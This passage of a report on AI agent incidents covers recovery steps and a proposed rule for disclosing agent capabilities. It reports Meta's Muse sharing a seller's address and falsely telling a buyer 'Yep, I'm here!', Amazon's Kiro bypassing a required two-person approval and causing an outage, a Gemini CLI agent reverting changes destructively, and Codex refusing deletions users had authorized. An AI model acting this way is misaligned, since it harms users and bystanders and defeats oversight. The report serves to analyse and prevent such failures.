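The zero partly reflects how Yan chose the reports. A developer who spots a dangerous command and refuses it has no incident that would meet the study's requirement of real consequences. The 16 are more informative, because even among users who watched their agents closely enough to write a detailed report, more than half found out too late to prevent damage.

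### Muse and the seller's address

Most of these users were experienced developers with access to logs. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had less information when he let Meta's personal agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Arntz (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that Robb entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Muse negotiated with a buyer, gave out the address and arranged a visit, and the buyer came while Robb was out.

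Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that when the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb says all of this happened without his knowledge.

Some of these events were hidden from Robb, while others followed from permissions he knew about but had not thought through:

| What Muse did | What Robb knew | Hidden or unexpected? |
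|---|---|---|
| Replied to a buyer | He had approved automatic replies | Neither |
| Gave the buyer his address | He had entered it for pickup, but says Muse never asked to share it | Unexpected |
| Agreed a sale and arranged a visit | He says Muse neither asked nor told him | Hidden when it happened, and unexpected |
| Told the buyer he was there | He didn't know anyone was coming | Hidden, and false |

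The address is the least clear of these. A buyer needs a pickup address, so giving it out after agreeing a sale is a reasonable interpretation of Robb's setup. But a human helper would probably have asked when he would be home. Once Robb approved automatic replies, Muse could send any reply without him checking it, including one that contained his address.

The two problems need different remedies. A label beside the address field, such as "Muse may give this to buyers without asking you", would have corrected the expectation. But Robb would still have needed a message at the time to know that someone was on the way. According to Techlicious, Muse notifies users before anything sensitive happens. If Robb's account is right, either Muse didn't treat a stranger's visit as sensitive or the notification failed.

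The account is based on Robb's description and the screenshots he posted. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorization it already had. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the settings and logs from that day. Meta later contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong.

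### Stopping the agent

People's options after an incident depend partly on choices made long before it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analyzed 695 incidents from two public collections and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on its model. An organization should therefore plan the following steps for each of its agents in advance. The steps draw mainly on the failures in Yan's cases, and nobody has tested them as a complete procedure.

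The first step is to stop the agent with a control that software enforces, such as ending the program or suspending its account. A typed message is only another instruction for the model to interpret. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then reversed its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without first checking for any.

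Closing the window may not stop an agent that runs on another computer. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so it may keep running after its user turns off their phone.

The next step is to confirm that the agent has stopped. This means checking for new file changes, outgoing messages, running programs and scheduled tasks that could restart it. A Codex user stopped the program while it was stuck condensing a long conversation, but the next message restarted the operation. In another Codex case, one part of the system reported an error although another part had already made the change. The error led to a second attempt, which duplicated the work.

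Of the 22 interventions in Yan's episodes with a known result, six fully contained the problem, eight did so partially and eight failed.

### Revoking access and saving the evidence

Someone should then revoke the agent's access at the outside service, for example in the user's Google or GitHub account. The service enforces this itself, whereas a switch in the assistant's settings may leave a credential valid or, as in Claude Cowork, let an old session keep its access. It's worth taking a screenshot of the connector's settings first, because disconnecting it may erase them.

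Revoking an agent's access can fail if the agent has a second route to the same account, such as a stored sign-in that a Python program can find. Trying a harmless action through each route shows whether the service refuses it. Revocation also can't retrieve what the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" such data. If the agent read a password, someone has to change it.

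Investigators need to save the evidence before anyone restarts, updates or reinstalls the program. This includes the conversation, the record of tool calls, the settings files, the program's version number and the outside service's activity log. The service's log is especially valuable because it records which requests arrived, regardless of what the agent's history contains.

Some evidence may be gone by the time someone investigates. In one case, Codex rejected a delegated review that the user had explicitly agreed to, because the consent arrived through another task's output. The program kept the refusal only in memory, so nobody could recover it later. Meta says it keeps a full audit trail of Muse's actions, according to Techlicious, but that helps an investigator only if Meta shares it. Saved logs can also contain passwords and private messages, so they shouldn't go into a public bug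 report unedited.

### Reconstructing what the agent could do

The investigator now needs the inventory of effective permissions as it stood when the incident happened. An update may have changed the defaults since then, so without a saved baseline, the investigator has to reconstruct the inventory from old settings files, version numbers and the vendor's announcements.

The setting shown on the screen may not be the one in effect. Some Codex users had chosen full access and told the program never to ask for approval, yet it refused to delete cache folders even after they authorized the deletion. The only explanation it gave was "blocked by policy". One user took apart the desktop app's code and found that a separately saved mode was overriding the visible setting. An investigator who had copied only the settings page would have recorded permissions that the agent didn't have.

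A good way to test an explanation is to repeat the action on a harmless target and change one setting at a time. In the case of the restored system variables, someone ran Codex with its snapshot feature on and then off, and a test variable that the user had excluded came back only when the feature was on. Such checks are often missing. By the study's index, 12 of the 30 explanations rest on the reporter's account alone. A reproduction or controlled comparison supports another 14, and source code or a developer of the product confirmed the other four.

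Published incident reports often leave out the details needed to work out what went wrong. Wang and colleagues wanted to classify agents by approval requirements, background activity and the range of actions they could take, but found that reports rarely recorded these consistently. An organization's own incident report should include all three and describe the gap between what people saw and what the system could do, because the remedy depends on that gap. A broken control needs a software fix, but if someone mistook an instruction for an enforced limit, the instruction should be replaced with a real limit.

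### Restoring a known state

Before restoring anything, someone should copy the current state, however bad it is, because the repair may destroy newer work or evidence. They should then decide separately what to do about the files, the agent's conversation and any outside systems, because returning the conversation to an earlier version doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

A backup may already contain the damage, as the user with the corrupted text file discovered. The investigator has to find when the damage began and test a backup from before then. That backup will lack everything people have done since, so they may have to restore later work piece by piece.

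The product can also show the wrong state as current. Several Codex users resumed an interrupted task and saw its history jump back to an older point, although their later work was still on disk. Anyone who trusted the screen might have asked the agent to redo finished work. One cause was a usage figure that the program had stored as a decimal, 82.0, which the code that rebuilt the history couldn't read. The developers merged a fix on September 2, 2026, but it didn't repair histories that were already stuck, so affected users had to edit the saved files by hand.

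Another Codex user restarted the program twice after an unexpected shutdown and found an old checkpoint with a Continue button. The user didn't press it because the agent might have repeated steps that had already had real effects. Yan found that recovery took at least a moderate amount of work in 18 of the 19 episodes where it was documented, and some of that work was deciding which record to believe.

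### Telling the people affected

The people affected may never have used the agent. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's agent Kiro, working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting customers who had no dealings with Kiro. The buyer in the Muse case did have a conversation to review, but it came from Robb's account and included a false statement that he was home.

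Notifying people should be the first step whenever someone can still avoid harm. If Robb had discovered the appointment an hour beforehand, messaging the buyer would have been more urgent than saving the logs. The first notice can be short, as long as it includes the known facts, what is still uncertain and what people should do, such as change a password or ignore an earlier message.

Notifying the people the agent contacted can fail if nobody knows who they are, which is another reason to save the outside service's log. It can also fail if the organization asks the same agent to write and send the notices before anyone has found out what went wrong. A person should send them, from an account the agent can't use.

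### What to change afterward

Where Yan's reports describe what users did next, most users stopped relying on the agent to follow a rule and looked for a mechanism they could inspect. One user added a check that runs before every write by a helper agent. Another moved the safety rules to a place where the agent would always load them, but this still relies on the model to follow them. Most reports end there, so it's unclear whether the changes lasted or worked.

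Yan also proposes three design requirements for the companies that make these products, as ideas to test rather than proven solutions:

- Show where a permission applies. When someone delegates a task, the interface should name the part that enforces each boundary, the actions it covers and anything that can bypass it. It should also make written instructions look different from enforced rules.
- Make the result of stopping visible. The product should distinguish finished actions from canceled ones and prevent a retry from doing the same work twice. A recurring task should display how many times it has run and when it will stop.
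- State which state a recovery restores. Before offering a Continue button, the product should show what it will repeat, and whether it is restoring the conversation, the files or an outside system.

The display Yan proposes would have helped the user whose folder rules covered only one way of opening files. It could have misled the Gemini CLI developer further if it had drawn on the same faulty list of active rules, so Yan also asks for a visible record that a check ran when the agent acted. For blocked actions, Yan wants the product to give a specific reason and let the user approve exactly that action. The Codex users who couldn't delete their own cache folders had already granted full access, so they had no broader permission left to grant.

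## Writing and testing a rule for disclosing capabilities

A disclosure rule states in advance which updates need a notice and which must wait for someone's approval, in terms that someone outside the company can check. Yan's three requirements describe what a good product should show its users, but a company could agree with all of them and still not know whether next week's update needs a notice or approval.

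### A rule in four clauses

Nobody has tried the draft rule below. In it, "operator" means whoever controls the assistant's settings, which is the administrator in an organization and usually the vendor for a personal account.

1. Record: the operator keeps a current list of the actions the assistant can take. For each action, the list gives the data it affects, whether the assistant can take it unattended, what enforces the limit and whether someone can undo it.
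2. Re-consent: if a change gives the assistant a new power to write, delete, spend or communicate externally, or lets it use such a power unattended for the first time, the new access stays off until the person who granted the old access accepts it.
3. Notice: if a change affects what the assistant can read, or removes something it could do, users and administrators get a notice, but the change doesn't wait.
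4. Log: every other change goes into a log that administrators and reviewers can read.

Someone can check each field of the record by trying the action. For the assistant that writes to Dana, the entry for sending email might look like this:

| Field | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send an email | Have the assistant send one to a test account |
| Data | Anything in the user's mailbox | Compare the entry with the scopes of the mail sign-in |
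| Unattended | Yes, in Auto mode | Start a new session, request an email and see whether a prompt appears |
| What enforces the limit | An automatic reviewer | Request a test message that the reviewer should stop |
| Can someone undo it? | No, once the message has left | Try to recall the test message |

### Justifying the thresholds

Writing, deleting, spending and communicating externally can all have effects that the user can't reverse or that fall on other people. Reading usually changes nothing, so most new reading tools need only a notice. The one exception should be access to a new kind of private data when an assistant already handles untrusted content and can send information out. This completes the combination that Parkinson and colleagues warn about, so that access should wait until the user consents again.

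The disclosure threshold has to depend on what a tool does rather than what it is called. PromptArmor reports that Google Drive's connector gained tools to delete, share, upload and overwrite files. Sharing a file with an outsider is external communication, even though the assistant sends no message. Slack's connector grew from 14 tools to 32 and can now invite people, who may then be able to read what others have written. An administrator who agreed to let the assistant edit messages has not thereby agreed to let it invite people. But a second tool for renaming files adds no new power if the assistant could already rename them.

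These thresholds would still keep the number of requests manageable in an average organization. PromptArmor doesn't report how many of the 1,686 tools added to existing connectors could write, but about 30% of all the tools in the two directories could. If the added tools were similar, about 500 of them could write, and 40 average connectors would gain about eight such tools in six weeks. Providers often add tools in batches (Zscaler added 122 in one day), so one request can cover several.

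Changes in wording are harder to sort. Nobody would read 1,127 requests to approve a rewritten description, but PromptArmor points out that a description could change from "do not call when data is sensitive" to "call every time". The operator can test for this by running the same 100 requests with the old and new text and comparing which tools the model calls. If the new text leads the model to write, delete, spend or send where it previously didn't, the change needs re-consent. If nothing differs, the new text probably affects fewer than 3% of such requests, because a 3% effect would show up at least once in 95% of tests:

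1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This works only if the 100 requests resemble real ones. A model may also respond differently to the same request the second time, so the operator should first run the old text twice to see how much the responses vary by chance.

The re-consent clause would have delayed Anthropic's August change to Claude Code for people who had never chosen a permission mode. Like pinning a default, this could have left some of them with weaker protection for longer. A vendor can recommend the new mode in the notice, but the delay is still a drawback of the rule.

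A change that only removes access takes effect immediately, so security fixes don't have to wait for a click. If the operator can't tell whether a change adds a power, the change should wait.

### Three versions of one record

Users, administrators and reviewers need different amounts of detail. For the change to Dropbox's connector, they might receive:

| Reader | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
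| User | Before the next task that could use Dropbox | A short notice |
| Administrator | As soon as the operator's software finds the change | The 16 new tools and their descriptions, the eight scopes (marked "unknown whether this is new access"), the approval setting for each group and the full text of the new instructions |
| Reviewer | At the next review, or immediately if the change voids a finding | Both versions of every definition, the test results, and a list of who accepted what and when |

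The operator's software should generate all three from the same record. If different teams write them, one version may still state an old limit after another version has been updated, as happened with Boeing's documents about MCAS.

The user's notice could read:

> Dropbox has changed. Your assistant could already edit some things there. An update adds seven more tools that can make changes, and four tools may now delete or overwrite files. We don't know whether you could recover them. The new tools are off. If you turn them on, the app will ask before each use, and the assistant can reach every file your account can open.
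>
> Keep off | See the list | Turn on

The notice is 73 words long, including the buttons. The numbers of tools come from PromptArmor's figures, but the approval setting and the range of files are assumptions that the operator would replace with facts from the record. The notice commits "the app" to asking because the software has to enforce the limit. It leaves out the scopes and the model's new instructions, which most users couldn't judge. If the administrator decides for the whole organization, users get the same text without the "Turn on" button.

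Some people who need the notice may not use the assistant at all. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A routine update to the first system could make the second less reliable, even if nobody has changed the second. The record should therefore name the systems that depend on the assistant's output, and the people responsible for those systems should get a notice too.

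### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant duties, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions for such a system to describe its capabilities and limitations, the measures for human oversight, and any changes the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, override its output and stop it. Neither article requires the provider to send a message when a planned change arrives.

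The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organization goes on using the system. *Article 3* defines this as a change that wasn't foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Commission hasn't yet added this year's amendments to its online text of Article 43, so anyone relying on it should check the official journal.

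Providers can avoid some reassessments by planning for more changes at the start, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. A connector's provider does something similar when it requests broad scopes on the first day. It's also unclear whether adding a tool counts as a substantial modification. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples. Schnurr suggests that the European Commission's guidelines should also consider external tools, new data sources and revised standing instructions, but the Commission was still preparing those guidelines in June 2026. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in what the Commission counts as a substantial modification.

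The definition works badly for general-purpose assistants, because most have never had a conformity assessment to compare a change with. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees an assistant, which some people in human resources use to compare job candidates. It's unclear whether this makes the assistant a high-risk system. If the vendor later adds tools that let the assistant act on its own, it might start contributing to hiring decisions even though nobody chose to use it for that.

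None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs change significantly afterward. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt for years. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their designs don't change.

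One existing duty covers ordinary assistants. According to the European Commission, providers have had to ensure since August 2, 2026, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This requirement doesn't cover what the system can do, so both assistants that wrote to Dana could meet it with the same label.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a medical device in advance. Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another application. The device must also be safe and effective without any of those changes.

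The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Healthcare Dive reports one of the FDA's examples, software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, show that it does, then update the label and inform users. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must carry out an approved plan exactly as written. A change that isn't in the plan, or that fails its tests, needs a new submission.

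The statute also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers can get some devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to an older device, but they must compare them with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one altered under a plan. This is a legal counterpart to comparing each update of an AI product with the configuration the reviewer tested.

An organization could make a similar agreement with a connector's provider. For example, the provider could add tools that read files in two named folders, as long as it tested them and updated the record, but any tool that writes would need new consent. The comparison with medical devices is weaker for broader assistants, because an alarm has one purpose and a measurable rate of false alarms, while nobody could list in advance everything a general assistant might do with a new tool.

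The statute allows the FDA to require new labeling, and to require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan, but it doesn't guarantee that users hear about every change. The rule proposed here is stricter because users get a notice even when a new capability works as intended.

### Rules and standards outside the law

Google's Chrome browser already requires a form of re-consent for extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that if an update needs more access than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Chrome doesn't count permissions it treats as relatively harmless or those an existing permission already includes. For example, an extension that can read the user's browsing history can also see the most visited sites without a new warning. In some cases where Chrome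 can't determine whether a new version needs more access, it disables the extension as a precaution.

Two features of Chrome's rule would cause problems for AI connectors. Chrome compares an update with every permission the user has ever granted and not revoked, so an extension can drop a permission in one version and regain it in a later one without asking again, even though a user who saw it disappear could reasonably think it was gone. Chrome also compares permissions by the warnings it shows for them. If a connector's only warning read "Edit your Dropbox", a new tool for deleting files might not trigger another one. The proposed rule avoids both problems by comparing actions and treating a restored capability as new.

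For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary effort from outside the companies that documents the features and safety measures of 30 agents. According to the index's website, 24 of them were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. They also found that developers publish far more about what their products can do than about safety. Business agents tended to have more autonomy once deployed than during design, which is another reason to base disclosure on the running system.

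Some experts want more formal standards. In *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among the areas they considered. The paper is an agenda for future work and doesn't oblige anyone to disclose anything. One of its contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

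The practical differences are clearest if each set of rules is applied to Dropbox's seven additional write tools:

| Rules | Binding? | Effect on the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | By law, from December 2027 at the earliest | None for an ordinary office assistant. A high-risk system might need a new assessment |
| AI Act duty to identify an AI system | By law, since August 2026 | None |
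| US plans for medical devices | By law, for medical devices only | If a device changed this much, the manufacturer would probably need FDA approval or an existing plan that covered the change |
| Chrome's rule for extensions | Google enforces it in its own browser | Chrome would disable the whole extension, unless an earlier permission covered the tools |
| AI Agent Index | No | The tools might appear in a later edition |
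| The proposed rule | Only if a company adopts it or a contract requires it | The new tools stay off while the old ones keep working |

### Objections to disclosure

If the rule fails, it will most likely be because people click "Turn on" without reading. A re-consent notice is a kind of permission list, and only 17% of the Android users in Felt and colleagues' study paid attention to one. People would get fewer requests under the proposed rule than under a system of permission prompts, and new access would stay off if they ignored the notice. But the notice doesn't protect people who accept it unread, and an organization with several fast-changing connectors would still get many requests. Letting one administrator decide would spare everyone else the requests, but a careless click by that administrator would affect the whole company.

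Disclosure could also help attackers choose targets, since an assistant that can send email unattended is more useful to them than one that can't. But attackers can already find much of this information. PromptArmor tracked the tools of 2,517 connectors from outside the companies that run them, and an attacker could do the same. Outsiders can't normally see an organization's internal details, such as which employees use auto mode or which safeguard failed its last test, so those belong in the versions for administrators and reviewers. A notice about an unfixed weakness may have to wait until the operator has switched off the affected feature. Attackers could also imitate the notices, so genuine ones should appear in a part of the interface that neither the model nor a connector can write to.

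The rule would cost small developers more than large ones. The EU's July regulation acknowledges the administrative burden on small companies and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplifies their documentation duties. Most of the record could come from definitions that a connector's developer has already written. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare versions automatically in their own directories, and a developer who corrected a description would have nothing more to do. However, software can't establish whether a deleted file is recoverable, so someone has to test that.

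Developers can also lose users whenever an update needs approval. In the forum thread *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (Idrees, 2025), the developer of an extension for improving AI prompts complained that Chrome had disabled it for every user after its first update, although the update requested no new permissions. Developers who expect this may ask for everything at launch to avoid asking again. The proposed rule weakens that incentive because a broad scope doesn't count as consent to tools that don't exist yet, but a developer could still include an unnecessary deletion tool at launch.

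Better automatic review wouldn't make disclosure unnecessary, though the claim that it would has the most evidence behind it. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89% of the planted commands, while testers stopped 13.6%. But an automatic reviewer judges whether an action fits what the user wants, and a user who doesn't know that the assistant can delete files has no reason to tell it not to. The reviewer also can't decide whether a company should give its assistant that power. The AI Act will require that people can understand and stop high-risk systems, so automatic review alone wouldn't satisfy the law for those systems.

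It doesn't follow from those arguments that informed users prevent more harm. In Yan's trial, the people who wrote their own rules had thought about the assistant's powers beforehand, but they blocked fewer excess actions than people who hadn't. If automatic reviewers keep improving, notices to individual users may eventually add little protection. Administrators would still need the information to decide what to connect, and investigators would need it after an incident.

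### Planting changes to test the rule

An operator can test much of the rule without recruiting anyone. Someone outside the team that manages the notices adds harmless changes to a test connector, then checks what happens:

| Planted change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A new tool deletes a dummy file | The tool stays off until the right person accepts it |
| Sending no longer requires approval | The assistant keeps asking until the right person accepts the change |
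| A new tool reads a second folder of public documents | The tool works, and users and administrators get a notice |
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake in a description | The change appears only in the log |
| A rewritten description makes the model send messages more often | The old description stays in use until the right person accepts the new one |
| The deletion tool disappears | The change takes effect immediately, and the people who used the tool get a notice |

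The tester should also compare the three versions of each notice with the record. If the user's version lists seven new tools and the administrator's lists six, they don't come from the same source. A product could pass every row and still leave some users unprotected, because they may misread a correct notice.

### Testing whether people notice

To test this, researchers could have participants work through an ordinary set of tasks with a simulated email assistant. In the middle of the session, the assistant changes. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four groups:

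| | Screen stays the same | Screen shows the proposed notice |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can now send without asking | Group A | Group B |
| The assistant can only search one more folder | Group C | Group D |

The rule would require approval before the assistant could send without asking, so participants in Group B see the request and can accept or refuse it. After either answer, they should know what the assistant can do. The search folder in Groups C and D makes it possible to measure false alarms, because some people may take any notice to mean that the assistant has become more dangerous.

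The researchers would measure four things:

- Detection: how many people in Groups A and B recognize, without a hint, that the assistant has gained or is requesting the power to send without asking?
- False alarms: how many people in Groups C and D wrongly believe this?
- Understanding: can people say whether the assistant can send, delete or forward a particular message, and whether it would ask first?
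- Decisions: do people check a message before leaving the assistant to finish, or switch off a power they don't want it to have?

The last measure needs tasks with a right answer. One request could contain an ambiguous date, so that someone who knows the assistant will send the reply immediately has a reason to clarify the date first. Participants could earn a small bonus for each message that arrives with the right date and lose some of it for unnecessary checking. Without that penalty, the safest strategy would be to check everything, and the bonus would reward people for distrusting the assistant even when it can't send messages.

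Like planted permission prompts, the changes should be rare. A follow-up session a week later would test whether participants remember what the assistant can do after the notice is gone.

### How many participants the test needs

The number depends on how many people would notice without any disclosure. Suppose the rate is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, and the researchers want to detect an increase to 25%. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions is

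n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The calculation is then

n = 7.84 × (0.1175 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.114² ≈ 184.

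Groups A and B would therefore need about 184 people each, or 368 in total. If researchers expected to discard a tenth of the sessions because of technical faults, they would recruit about 205 people per group.

The 13.6% is borrowed from a measure of how often testers refused a dangerous command, which isn't the same as noticing a new capability, so a figure from a small pilot study should replace it. The expected improvement affects the required sample size even more. Detecting an increase from 13.6% to 20% would require about 531 people in each group.

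Detecting an increase in false alarms can require a larger sample. If 5% of Group C wrongly believed that the assistant could send without asking, the researchers would need about 431 people in each of Groups C and D to detect an increase to 10%. With 184 in each, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the notice raised the rate to about 13%. They should decide beforehand how many false alarms would be acceptable, because a small study could show no significant difference even if the problem were large.

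Detection and false alarms also need to be read together. Suppose one design produces 25% detection with 5% false alarms, and another produces 60% detection with 50% false alarms. The second looks better on detection alone. Psychologists often combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. The first design scores about 0.97 and the second about 0.25. The second mostly makes people suspicious, whether or not anything important has changed.

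The notice could work better than the ordinary screen and still leave most people uninformed. If it raised detection from 13.6% to 25%, three-quarters of participants would still miss the change. The researchers should therefore set a separate pass mark, such as 80% of people correctly answering whether the assistant can send without asking. With 184 people, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so 86% would be a more convincing pass.

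### Why satisfaction and click rates mislead

Companies often evaluate a notice by asking users whether they like it, but in Yan's trial, people's sense of control didn't show which design protected them worst. O'Brien and colleagues cite an older study in which people became more confident in a spreadsheet because it displayed results, even with no sign that the results were correct. A polished notice could similarly make people feel informed without teaching them anything.

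Click rates are just as hard to interpret. If 95% of users click "Turn on", they may have wanted the new tools, or they may have clicked only to continue. Few clicks on "See the list" could mean that the short notice was enough or that nobody read it. Clicks are informative only when the researchers know which answer was right for each person's task, as they do in the test with planted changes.

Understanding is a better measure because it seems to affect what people do. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which people who judged an AI's abilities more accurately made better decisions, or won more often when they played a game with it. Those studies didn't test disclosures about tools or permissions, so researchers should still measure decisions directly.

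Administrators and reviewers need their own test, with connector records instead of an email task. Fewer of them are available, so each would judge several changes and choose between re-consent, a notice and a log entry. The researchers can't count every judgment as a separate participant, because a careless administrator is likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose 20 administrators each judge 20 changes, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1. The 400 judgments then carry about as much information as

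400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 138

independent ones. Recruiting 40 administrators to judge ten changes each would raise that to about 211 without collecting any more judgments.
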